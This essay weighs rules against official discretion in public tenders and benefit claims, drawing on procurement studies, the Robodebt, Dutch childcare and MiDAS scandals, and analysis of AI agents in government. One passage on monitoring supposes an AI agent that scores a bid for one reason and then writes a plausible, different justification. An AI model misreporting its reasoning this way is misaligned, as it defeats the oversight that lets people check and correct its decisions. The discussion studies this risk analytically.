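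An office can also log each document an agent opens, each query it runs and each draft of its reasons, whereas a private conversation between an evaluator and a bidder leaves no log. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, adds that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people. Once an office finds a fault in an agent, it can try to fix every copy at once, but nobody has a method for removing the same prejudice from 500 evaluators.

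The best argument for giving AI agents discretion may be that they can be tested. Suppose an agent wrongly favours a bidder in one file out of 500. A trial on 100 files would miss the fault about 82% of the time, but a trial on 5,000 files would almost certainly include it, about ten times on average. The office could then run paired tests on the same files, changing only the bidder's name or home town. No official would sit through 5,000 practice tenders, and an official who saw the same bid twice under different names would notice.

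Someone still has to recognise the mistakes in a trial. For old tenders, the only marks to compare with are those of past evaluators, some of whom may have been helping their friends. A trial from January is also little evidence about a model that the supplier introduces in March, and bidders will write differently once they know what is reading their bids.

### Treating an agent like a government agency

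Caputo asks whether people should let AI systems help govern AI, for instance by proposing the thresholds at which a company must test its models. His answer comes from American administrative law, which deals with public agencies in general, so it also applies fairly easily to tenders and benefit claims. Legislators give agencies power because agencies know more than they do. For the same reason, legislators and judges struggle to tell when an agency has drifted from its purpose or come under an industry's control. Caputo thinks anyone who delegates to a capable AI system has both of these problems.

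American law handles them with limits and procedures. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. A city that applied these rules to an AI evaluator would have to define "best value" for each tender, and might not let the agent evaluate bids for its largest contracts.

Agencies must also give their true reasons for a decision, not plausible ones written afterwards. This lets judges supervise work they couldn't do themselves. Under "hard look" review, a court that knows nothing about bridges can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and explained its decision. A court hearing firm A's complaint wouldn't need to re-score firm B's bid. It could check whether the agent had read A's maintenance plan and whether the record contained a reason for B's score of 84.

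Before an agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. If the city published the agent's instructions in the same way before anyone had bid, firm A could ask then why half a kilogram of battery matters.

Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and suggests that an accountable person might still need to accept or reject some of what the AI proposes. The analogy is weakest on the requirement to give true reasons. He hopes that researchers can give better assurance about an AI system than courts ever get about a human agency, by examining the model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning. Monitoring works only if the written reasoning is what produced the mark. An agent could give a bid a mark of 84 because it sounded confident, then write a sensible paragraph about maintenance costs.

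Penalties also work less well on AI agents than on officials. When a court throws out an agency's decision, the staff lose months of work and the agency's head is embarrassed, so they take more care next time. An AI agent loses nothing, so the penalty has to deter whoever deployed it. Courts are also less inclined to trust experts than they were. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer because, in Caputo's account, it thought deference gave them too much autonomy with too little oversight. Judges who take that view are unlikely to give an agency's AI more latitude than the agency itself.

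### The case for officials who answer for their decisions

Those who would keep discretion with people hold that citizens are owed more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* describes accountable discretion, backed by reasons, as a core commitment of democratic government. In this account, algorithmic tools work from statistical regularities, so they handle unusual cases badly and weaken a person's claim to individual consideration. The article therefore treats which decisions an office may standardise as a constitutional question, and it recommends a "centaur" arrangement in which AI supports officials without replacing them.

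Part of that criticism applies better to statistical scores than to agents, which can respond to a letter like the flood claimant's. Lam's objection to AI has the same weakness. He describes a deep-learning system as the equation that best fits past verdicts, one no human can understand, and he likens AI to the administrator who refused the coffee. An agent allowed to make exceptions would probably have approved the coffee. A fairer concern is whether anyone could then establish why it did.

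If the agent refuses the flood claimant, sends her a clear letter and answers her questions at midnight, she may get a better explanation than an overworked office would have sent, but no official has taken responsibility for it. An official who tells her that a bank statement can't replace payslips has to say the same to the next claimant or explain the difference, and a tribunal can ask that official under oath whether that was the real reason. Econlib reports that Lam wants officials with discretion to work from a stated moral framework that citizens are entitled to know. Most letters from benefits offices fall well short of that standard, and an agent's letter should be compared with the letters claimants get now.

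Schmitz and Bryson want a human at the end of every line of accountability, and they don't think AI makes this impossible. They call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost an "ethics sink", and they blame such sinks on the people who design the institution and its technology. They also require that the people who work with an AI system in a bureaucracy can verify that it functions correctly, and that the system doesn't damage the bureaucracy's faithfulness to the law or its care for the long term.

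Their argument shows that a person must answer for each decision, but not that a person must make it. Voters remove the politicians at the top, not caseworkers, and a chain of command could run from those politicians to the manager of an AI agent as well as to a caseworker. This is difficult because the manager has to verify the system. A manager who can't tell whether the agent is working properly will take the blame for its errors without being able to prevent them, and the claimant gains little from that.

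The strongest argument for giving officials discretion rests on their power to refuse. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that a bureaucracy benefits from employing people with different moral outlooks. Sticklers and soft-hearted officials notice different wrongs, question instructions and occasionally go to the press. Better information processing can't replace this variety and may reduce it.

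Suppose a minister wants to cut off benefits in a district that voted for the opposition. If 200 caseworkers have to carry out the order, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one will expose it is about 98%. If three technicians can carry it out by changing an AI agent's instructions, and each has the same 2% chance of exposing it, the chance falls to about 6%. Real caseworkers don't act independently, because they fear the same minister and watch one another, so 98% is too high, but the difference would still be large. Bullock and colleagues list automated discretion among the changes that could help produce a "despotic Leviathan", their term for a state too strong for its society to restrain.

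An agent might also refuse, since developers train models to turn down some requests, but that would give a private company a say in which government orders are carried out. Officials' consciences can also mislead them. The southern caseworkers who called Black mothers' homes "unsuitable" were using moral judgement, and an official who can refuse an unlawful order can also obstruct a lawful one. Schmitz and Bryson accept that a bureaucracy that carries out new laws faster and more completely may be less able to resist a government that has gone to extremes.

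To guard against bad officials, Lam would give each one a budget of exceptions that grows as the official shows good judgement. Ethics boards could recommend removing those who repeatedly make serious moral errors. His example of an official who has earned more discretion is a police officer with no complaints of excessive force. Counting complaints could mislead in procurement, where the losers complain. A buyer who shares the contracts out among a few local firms may receive no complaints, while one who breaks up a cartel may receive many.

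### The facts that divide the three positions

Much of the disagreement between defenders of rules, advocates of AI agents and advocates of accountable officials comes down to questions that evidence can answer:

- When officials gain discretion over contracts and jobs, how often do they use it to choose better, and how often to help their friends? Researchers have tested part of this in an experiment with purchasing officers in Punjab.
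- How many deserving claimants do rigid rules turn away, and do caseworkers with discretion turn away fewer?
- How far can a bidder or applicant raise an AI evaluator's mark without improving the bid or the application?
- Which bidders and applicants does an AI evaluator favour when nobody is trying to influence it?
- Who can change the agent's model or instructions, and would anyone outside notice?
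- Can a losing bidder or a refused claimant find out why the agent decided as it did, and get a wrong decision reversed?
- Do officials who sign an agent's recommendations check them, and do they ever say no?

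## What happened when officials gained discretion over contracts and jobs

Governments often change the contract value below which officials may buy without an open auction, which lets economists compare what officials do before and after they gain or lose discretion. The results conflict. With more freedom, Hungarian officials paid higher prices to less productive firms, while officials in Punjab, Pakistan, paid less for the same goods. The evidence on hiring is more consistently against discretion, though one study found that strict examinations brought little benefit.

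### How crowding below a threshold reveals manipulation

Many procurement laws allow a simple procedure for small purchases and require a formal one, such as an auction, above a set value. The buyer usually estimates the value before choosing the procedure, so a buyer who wants to avoid an auction can enter an estimate of 24.9 million when the limit is 25 million.

One such estimate proves nothing, because some purchases really do cost 24.9 million. Thousands of estimates are more informative. If nobody cared about the limit, there would be nearly as many contracts just above it as just below. When contracts pile up below the limit and go missing above it, buyers must have adjusted them. Economists call this pile-up bunching. Some invented figures for a limit of 25 million show how they measure it:

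| Estimated value (millions) | Contracts expected without the limit | Contracts observed |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 | 104 | 104 |
| 24–25 | 100 | 180 |
| 25–26 | 96 | 41 |
| 26–27 | 92 | 67 |
| 27–28 | 88 | 88 |

The band just under the limit has 80 more contracts than the 100 expected, an excess of 80%, and the two bands above the limit together have 80 fewer than expected. The expected numbers come from years without the limit, or from a smooth curve fitted to contracts far from it. If the shortfall above the limit is larger than the excess below it, buyers have given up some purchases altogether.

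Bunching doesn't show why buyers adjusted their contracts. One may want to help a friend, and another may want to avoid two months of paperwork. Bunching also makes comparisons between contracts on either side of the limit unreliable, because buyers who avoid auctions may be better or worse at buying than others.

### Hungary and the Czech Republic

In 2011 Hungary's parliament let public bodies skip the open auction for goods and services that they expected to cost less than 25 million forints, then about $90,000. They could instead invite as few as three firms and exclude the rest. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, examined about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014. Buyers used invitation-only procedures for about 3.5% of contracts before the reform and more than half afterwards.

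After the reform, a spike in contracts appeared just below 25 million. The spike remained when Szucs added up each buyer's purchases from the same firm over a year, which suggests that split orders don't explain most of it. Most of these buyers had apparently made their projects smaller so they could choose who did the work.

Szucs also had data on the political connections of the 500 firms that earned the most from public contracts. A firm counted as connected if, for example, one of its owners, managers or board members had stood for election. The spike was larger among tenders that included a firm connected to the governing party. In Szucs's model, buyers in those tenders would give up 25 percentage points more of a contract's value to gain discretion than buyers choosing only among unconnected firms.

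Near the limit, invitation-only contracts cost about 9% more than auctioned ones, relative to the buyer's own estimate, and the winning firms were about 32% less productive. Szucs used contracts from before the reform to separate the effect of discretion from differences between the public bodies that sought it and those that didn't. This left a price difference of 8% and a productivity gap of 12%, or 6% and 10% in a second model. Most of the original productivity gap therefore arose because public bodies that would have picked less productive firms anyway were more eager to avoid auctions.

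The final version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), also finds higher prices, less productive winners and an advantage for connected firms. Neither version measures delays or cost overruns, so some of the extra money may have bought better work, though that would be surprising from less productive firms.

The 2017 draft's simulations put the best limit on discretion at about 6 million forints, and the draft didn't recommend abolishing discretion. A low limit helped somewhat in the model because the worst buyers shrank their contracts to get under it, which left them with less money to spend.

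In 2012 the Czech Republic lowered the value below which officials could award construction contracts through a simpler procedure, which gave them more discretion, from 20 million to 10 million koruna. In 2016 it raised that limit to 50 million. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) found that contract values moved to the new limits. Final prices fell when officials lost discretion but didn't rise when they gained it. Contracts won by politically connected firms did not improve under the stricter rules, although preventing favouritism was a main reason for those rules.

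That last result may be fragile. In their preliminary slides, *Discretion and Political Favoritism*, Celis, Titl and Schotanus (2024) had reported lower prices for connected firms too. The slides also show why bunching alone is weak evidence of favouritism. After the 2012 reform, contracts just below the new limit rose by 52% among firms with both party donations and personal ties to politicians, but the estimates imply a rise of about 61% among firms without connections. Many buyers seem to have wanted the simpler procedure regardless of who would win.

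Baranek and Titl (2024) provide better evidence on the cost of favouritism. In *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement*, they found that favouring connected Czech firms raised prices by 6% of the estimated cost without improving quality.

### Italy: more connected winners, fewer delays

In July 2011 Italy raised the limit for negotiated procedures in public works from €500,000 to €1 million. In these procedures, officials choose which firms to approach and can bargain over terms. Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues (2018), in *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement*, studied 9,079 municipal tenders worth between €200,000 and €800,000. They compared how the winning firms changed after the reform in tenders above €500,000, where officials had gained discretion, and in tenders below it, where the rules stayed the same. A recession or a change of government should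 affect both groups, so a difference between them suggests that the reform had an effect.

The reform greatly increased the share of contracts won by firms with a local politician among their owners or administrators, and the winning firms were less productive. Fewer firms took part, but they were otherwise similar to earlier participants, so officials were choosing differently from a similar pool. Baltrunaite and colleagues found these effects mainly in municipalities with a higher risk of corruption, less educated politicians and officials, and poor transparency. Once they had more discretion, municipalities also published less about how projects turned out.

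In *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (2020), Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues judged Italian officials' discretion more favourably. They matched over 200,000 auctions for road and building contracts with a confidential police database, and marked a firm as suspect if police had investigated an owner or top manager for corruption. Suspect firms won 17% of the contracts.

Negotiated procedures were no more likely than open auctions to produce a suspect winner, as long as officials invited the required number of firms. When they invited too few, the chance of a suspect winner rose by 1.9 percentage points, or about 11%. Auctions that scored quality as well as price raised the chance by one percentage point, or about 6%. In one case that reached Italy's highest court, officials had written scoring formulas on the advice of favoured firms, for example by asking for a particular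 brand of machinery.

Officials the police had investigated were 2.9 percentage points more likely to use one of these two riskier methods. But places with at least one such official used the methods less often, perhaps because someone senior was restricting their use.

As Italy loosened its limits, negotiated procedures grew from 10% of auctions in 2006 to 60% in 2012. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that this increased the share of suspect winners by only 0.05% and cut delays by 14%. They suggest that the earlier rules were too strict.

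Both conclusions could be right. A town may favour a councillor's firm for building work without breaking the law, in which case the police data won't include it. A police investigation also doesn't prove guilt, and corrupt firms that nobody suspects count as clean. The study of connected winners covers only municipalities, while the police data also cover ministries, provinces, hospitals and state companies.

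The type of public body also mattered in the early 2000s, when the limits were €200,000 and €300,000. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022) looked for bunching in about 35,000 contracts. Among ministries, the national road authority and other bodies run by appointed officials, the excess of contracts just below €300,000 was nearly six times the number expected there. Municipalities and provinces, which answer to voters, had no such spike.

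Falsifying a contract's value to avoid an auction was illegal, but the public seems to have gained from it. Below the €300,000 limit, manipulation by appointed bodies cut delays and cost overruns by 35% each. It also cut winning firms' discounts by 11%, so the agreed prices were higher. Below €200,000, the discounts rose slightly, and delays and overruns fell by about half as much.

Manipulation also increased the share of contracts going to recent winners, by 47% around the higher limit. Tirole would worry about such repeated dealings, because they build the trust that favours depend on. But these bodies were more likely to rehire firms that had performed well. When Italy lowered the limits in 2006, appointed bodies used discretion about half as often on the affected contracts, and their delays rose by 92%. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, an earlier study by three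 of the same economists, also found more repeat winners under discretion, but no worse results.

### Punjab, the United States and Brazil

In all these countries, officials had some say in whether they used discretion. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* by working with the government of Punjab to assign discretion at random among 600 procurement officers, who bought items such as paper, pens and cleaning products. One group received more autonomy, another bonuses for getting good value, a third both and a fourth neither.

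An officer in Punjab normally needs approval from a separate audit office before paying a supplier. The auditors can ask for more documents and hold up the payment. In the autonomy group, the auditors could ask only for documents on a fixed list, and each officer had about $1,000 in cash to spend without their approval.

Bandiera and colleagues recorded the exact features of over 21,000 purchases across two years so they could compare prices for the same kind of item. Prices varied widely. VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020) reports that officers paid from 3.5 to 115 rupees for pens worth 25. Giving officers autonomy lowered prices by 9% on average without reducing quality. Bonuses alone lowered them by 3%, which could have been due to chance.

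Autonomy cut prices by up to 20% where auditors left many approvals until the end of the financial year, but saved nothing where they approved purchases promptly. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the 9% saving. It does fit the officers' stated view that missing paperwork was a bigger threat to their careers than paying too much.

The Punjab experiment, which people often cite as a victory for discretion over rules, also imposed a rule on auditors. They had been free to demand whatever documents they liked, and now had to follow a list. Some of the 9% may have come from reducing the auditors' discretion.

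In the United States, federal officials can use simplified procedures for contracts below a set value, which rose from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 fiscal year. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found that contracts bunched below the old limit and then below the new one. Raising the limit also led to about 4,000 additional contracts a year, which suggests the full procedure had been stopping some purchases altogether.

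Contracts between the two limits performed better once officials could use the simplified procedure. Cost overruns fell by about $2,800 per contract, or 32%, and delays by nearly six days, or 7%. Fewer contracts ended early. These figures measure how smoothly the work went rather than what the government received, so Carril checked them against senior officials' ratings of 390 federal IT projects. Projects with better ratings tended to have smoother contracts.

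Brazil is one of the few places where a study could observe the quality of the goods officials bought. Officials there didn't need to hold an auction for purchases below 8,000 reais, a limit that later rose to 17,600. In *The Bright Side of Discretion in Public Procurement*, Fazio (2022) used about 2.5 million purchases that recorded the product's brand. There were seven times as many purchases just below the limit as just above it, and prices for the same kind of product were 22.9% higher just below it. Within a single brand, prices were only 11.8% higher, so about half of the extra cost went to more expensive brands, which also tended to score better in a consumer association's tests.

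In public hospitals, better brands explained the whole price difference. Hospitals that bought more of their essential medicines without auctions also had slightly lower death rates. Fazio compared hospitals in the same state and accounted for spending on patients, but better-run hospitals might still both choose suppliers more carefully and lose fewer patients. Administrative offices used the same freedom to buy premium pens and printer cartridges.

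Chile also had mixed results when it loosened purchasing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization*, by Castro Mendez, Yarygina and Villalba Ortega, found that the looser rules made purchasing much faster, but unit prices rose on larger contracts and stayed the same on small ones.

### Discretion over jobs

A manager who picks someone whom a test ranked lower may know something the test missed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, checked whether this was usually true at 15 companies that employed low-skilled service workers. The companies introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers overrule it. After that, new workers stayed about 15% longer.

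Managers who often hired applicants the test rated yellow while green ones were available had workers who left sooner. If their exceptions had rested on good private knowledge, these managers should have done at least as well as those who followed the test. Some exceptions may still have been right, and the result concerns jobs where staying a few months longer counts as success, whereas a hospital choosing a surgeon would need a different measure.

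Those managers may simply have trusted their own judgement too much. Officials who make public appointments also have a motive to choose badly on purpose. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) studied governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. For much of that time the minister in charge of the colonies could appoint governors at will. Ministers changed often, so the same governor might have social ties to one minister and none to the next.

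When colonial governors had ties to the minister, they were posted to colonies that paid more, granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. These differences disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments in 1930. Xu compared the same governors under ministers they did and didn't have ties to, so the results can't just reflect weaker candidates having better friends. Governors seem to have worked less hard when a friend was judging them.

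*Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) compares supporters of politicians who narrowly won local elections in Brazil with supporters of politicians who narrowly lost. Close results are partly luck, so the two groups should be similar. Supporters of the winners got many more public jobs, and the people chosen for political reasons were less competent.

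Economists have used the Pendleton Act to test whether hiring by examination reduces the harm done by patronage. Aneja and Xu (2024), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, followed US post offices as the Act spread to more cities. Post offices that came under it made fewer delivery errors and became more productive, especially in election years, when staff would otherwise have lost their jobs to party supporters.

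Moreira and Pérez (2024), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, found that examinations brought clerks with better professional backgrounds into the customs service, and fewer of them left, but revenue collection didn't become more cost-effective. Customs offices also hired more people for posts exempt from the examinations. This resembles bunching below a contract limit, because officials who lost discretion over some posts turned to the posts where they still had it.

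### Why the results differ

Discretion helps when the person using it shares the institution's goals. Carril built a model of American procurement around this idea and estimated that well-meaning officials handle over 82% of purchases. If discretion saved 3% on each of those purchases, the loss on each of the remaining 18% would have to reach about 14% before discretion made the average result worse. If well-meaning officials handled only half of the purchases, a 3% loss on each of the others would cancel the savings.

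But Carril inferred the 82% mainly from how much worse contracts performed under stricter rules, not from a count of honest officials, so it isn't independent evidence that officials deserve more freedom.

The approver's interests matter as much as the buyer's. A rule that requires approval gives the approver discretion, and Punjab's officers saved money when they were freed from an obstructive approver. Bosio and colleagues, cited by Bandiera and colleagues, compared countries and found that strict procurement laws help in most poor countries and do harm in richer ones. The results from Punjab and Hungary don't fit that pattern. The interests of the particular people who buy and approve seem to explain more than a country's income, which is a rough guide to those interests.

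Competition and later checks limit what a bad official can do. In Italy, negotiated procedures became riskier when officials invited too few firms. An Italian town using its new freedom above €500,000 had to consult at least ten firms, while a Hungarian buyer could invite three. This may be one reason the Hungarian results were worse, although the countries differ in too many other ways to be sure. Punjab's officers still had to record what they bought, and researchers visited offices at random to check. Officials have much less to fear when they can hide the results as well as choose the supplier, as in the Italian municipalities that stopped reporting on their projects.

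Discretion is also more useful when a buyer can't fully describe good work in advance. A specification for printing paper can cover nearly everything that matters, so an official's judgement adds little. Medicines and road repairs are harder to specify, so a low bid can more easily meet the specification and still turn out to be poor quality. Punjab seems to be an exception, because its officers bought very simple goods and still did better with autonomy. But their savings came from avoiding delays and spending more time on purchasing, rather than from judging quality better.

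The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The Hungarian data show the agreed price, while the American data show what happened afterwards. Suppose firm A wins at 100 and later charges another 8, while firm B wins at 110 and charges nothing extra. B would look better in a study of overruns, even though A cost the city less. An official who gives a friend a generous price can make the contract look well managed, because the friend has no need to ask for more. Falling overruns are good evidence for discretion only if agreed prices don't rise by as much.

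### What carries over to an AI agent

The officials in these studies were all human. An AI agent has no friends to reward, so the estimates of the harm from favouritism don't measure the harm an AI evaluator would do.

Bunching could easily continue, because an official would still estimate the value of each purchase. Suppose a city lets an AI agent judge contracts below €500,000 and leaves larger ones to a committee. If officials expect the agent to choose firm B, one who wants that result can estimate €490,000, and one who doesn't can estimate €510,000. The city could detect this by the same method of counting contracts on each side of the limit, but only after many awards.

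An honest AI agent would not solve the problem of too few invitations either. If an official invites only B and two rivals with no chance of winning, the agent will choose B. Anyone who uses the encouraging Italian results to argue for AI discretion should therefore also want a rule about who may bid, or an agent that searches for bidders itself.

Appointed Italian officials probably did well partly because they knew which firms had finished earlier jobs on time. An AI agent would need a written record of this. Some municipalities published less once they had discretion, and an agent there would have had little information beyond the bidders' promises.

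The Punjab results suggest that a government could try automating document checks before giving an AI agent any discretion over suppliers. Much of the saving came from limiting what slow auditors could demand, and fixed code can check a fixed list of documents in seconds. Automating these checks wouldn't capture the whole benefit, since Bandiera and colleagues estimate that about 62% of the effect of autonomy came from officers spending more time on procurement. An agent can compare prices at any hour, but whether it would find the same bargains is untested.

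The hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li suggests that letting humans override an AI evaluator may not improve its decisions. The managers in the study made the final hiring decisions, and often made them badly. The companies could tell whose judgement to trust because they knew how long each new worker stayed. A city that overrules its AI evaluator will see how its own choice performs, but not how the AI's choice would have performed.

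## How rigid rules and discretion have each failed benefit claimants

A firm that loses a tender usually has lawyers, other customers and a reason to complain, while a person who loses a benefit may have none of these and may need the money within days. The public fears that procurement officials will favour their friends, but the bigger danger in benefits is that an official or a computer system will refuse money that the law grants, or demand it back. Governments have done this on a large scale, both with rigid automated systems and by leaving decisions to officials' judgment.

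### Robodebt

Australian income support depends on what a claimant earns in each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government looked for overpayments by comparing claimants' own reports with tax records, which showed what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how an automated process spread that total evenly over the period's fortnights and compared the average with what the claimant had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked her to prove that she hadn't under-reported. If she couldn't, it demanded repayment.

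Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost her job and spent the year's other 13 fortnights on benefit, truthfully reporting no earnings. The process averaged her annual income of A$26,000 over the whole year, so it assumed she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefit. Suppose also, to keep the payment rules simple, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100.

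Benefit due on her real earnings = 500

Benefit due on the average = 500 − 0.50 × (1,000 − 100) = 50

Apparent overpayment = 13 × 450 = A$5,850

The department routinely added a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to A$6,435, even though she owes nothing. The method would have been right for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University analysed the government's own data and found that almost no claimants with any income had completely stable earnings in those years.

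In its 2023 report, a Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, to be shared by about 125,000 registered claimants (The New Daily, 2026). Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 to be paid (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

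### The Dutch childcare allowance

Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance in advance, based on an estimate, and must pay part of the cost themselves. If the tax authority later revised the allowance, the law made the parent liable for "the entire amount of the recovery". According to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), officials took this to mean that a parent who couldn't document the hours of care or her own contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance, even if she had acted in good faith.

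A parent who received an allowance of €30,000 and should have contributed €3,000 herself might have receipts for only €2,700 of that. Cutting her allowance in proportion would cost her €3,000. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she owed the full €30,000, and the authority could reclaim allowances going back five years.

Social workers removed over 1,600 children from families affected by the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, according to *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024). By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress (House of Representatives, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). A parliamentary inquiry blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts, and concluded in *Blind voor mens en recht* (House of Representatives, 2024) that badly drafted laws had erased the difference between fraud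 and a mistake.

### MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, claimants said the system sent them a questionnaire when their records didn't match an employer's. If they didn't answer within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud. Fines followed automatically, and the state admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan.

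Published error rates for MiDAS vary because they count different cases. The state acknowledged that 93% of the fraud findings no person had reviewed were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, but people with strong cases are the most likely to appeal. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, partway through rechecking about 28,000 cases, it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year.

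The completed review, which gives the best overall figure, reversed 85% of 62,784 fraud accusations against 49,910 people. The agency refunded $20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). A later $20 million settlement covered only people whose pay or property the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. Lawyers for the two sides listed about 8,100 such people, according to the AI Incident Database.

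### How much of this was rigidity?

Robodebt is a poor example of a rule applied too strictly. The law required officials to use what a claimant had earned in each fortnight, but they broke this rule because they had annual figures and wanted savings. The woman in the example would have owed nothing if the department had fed her payslips into fixed code that applied the rule.

They also had warnings. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 left averaging out and promised no change to how officials assessed income. A pilot then suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had deliberately misled colleagues while they prepared the cabinet proposal, and that another had misled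 the Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman cleared the scheme that April, and it continued for more than two years.

Rigidity did make Robodebt much bigger. The Royal Commission described the software as "extremely rigid" and unable to go outside its coded steps, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Officials had previously examined about 20,000 discrepancies for each year and contacted employers when necessary. The new scheme began with 866,857 discrepancies from three years. An official who phoned an employer would have discovered the 13 empty fortnights. The automated process left it to the claimant to contact the employer, and the claimant might have to find payslips from a firm that had closed.

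In the Netherlands, rigidity deserves more of the blame. Even when officials had every fact right, the repayment was far out of proportion to the missing receipts, and the law had no workable hardship clause. One official body had warned against passing the law without one, while another had feared that a clause would lead to frequent appeals, a standard argument for rules. But the strict reading of the law was also a choice, since the government's own legal adviser had recommended individual assessments in 2009, and in October 2019 the highest administrative court decided that the law allowed them after all.

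Michigan tried to identify fraud with a rule that compared records, but no rule of that kind can establish fraud, which depends on what a person knew and intended. A mismatch between two records looks the same whether the claimant lied or the employer made a typing error. The agency could have used mismatches to choose whom to call. Instead, it treated claimants' silence as proof of guilt, and the state auditor found that it had often failed to give the accused proper notice.

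In both Australia and Michigan, claimants who didn't answer were presumed to owe the money. Human officials applying the same presumption would have produced many of the same false debts, only more slowly. Agencies also had a financial incentive to accuse people. A Michigan fund that collected penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public (2016), and legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the budget. The Dutch inquiry found that the money recovered from wrongly paid benefits had encouraged officials to look for fraud where there was none.

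### When the result depends on the official

State offices in the United States assign disability claims to examiners more or less by rotation, so each examiner should get a similar mix of applicants. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) compared lenient examiners with strict ones and estimated that for about 23% of applicants, the final result depended on which examiner received the file. Examiners still have this discretion even though part of the programme's standard is a fixed grid of age, education and physical capacity.

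Asylum decisions, like benefit decisions, can require a judgement about whether to believe someone with few documents, and they vary even more. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that a Colombian applicant in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. If those two judges saw similar cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83 in every 100. The law can't require both answers, so at least 83 of their 200 decisions on those cases would have been wrong.

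Discretion gives claimants some hope of a lenient decision, but prejudice reduces that hope for members of a disfavoured group. American caseworkers, for example, judged Black mothers' homes "unsuitable". A government can easily turn such prejudice into a rule, as Louisiana did in 1960. Its legislature cut off aid to any mother who had had a child outside marriage since she first received it, unless she proved to a local board that she now kept a suitable home. The condition on births was easy to check and didn't mention race, but about 95% of the roughly 23,000 children the state removed from its rolls were Black.

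The Dutch tax authority also abused its discretion within a rigid scheme. To help choose which parents to investigate, it used a self-learning risk model that included nationality as an indicator. Officials then labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. In 94% of those cases the label was unjustified, often because officials had recorded no reason or had no clear evidence. A fraud team had assumed that 80% of the recipients it investigated were "bad". In the best-known investigation, of parents who used one childminding agency, it eventually found no fraud.

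### What AI agents already do with claims

Just Security's public law article *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* contrasts human judgement, which tends to treat equal cases unequally, with machine judgement, which tends to overlook relevant differences between cases. AI agents don't fully fit either description, because they can take account of an unusual letter but may also give two similar claimants different answers.

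The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was using AI to read the roughly 25,000 letters claimants send each day and move vulnerable people up the queue. Anyone the system misses waits longer. In 2024, Nevada's unemployment agency hired Google to build a system that reads the evidence and transcript of an appeal and drafts a ruling for a human referee. The agency expected drafts in minutes rather than hours, but a referee with a finished draft and more appeals waiting has little reason to reread the transcript.

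In 2025 the agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, announced a trial called WISeR in six states from January 2026. Private companies would use AI to review requests for certain treatments before Medicare paid, and only a licensed clinician could turn a request down. But the clinicians would work for the companies, which would earn a share of the spending they averted. This payment rewards refusals much as Michigan's penalty fund did.

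In some Australian services, humans decide even less. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complains that when a tribunal finds a mistake in an automated assessment, it can only send the case back to the same system for another assessment. If the fault is in the system rather than the data, the claimant can win every appeal and still get the same result.

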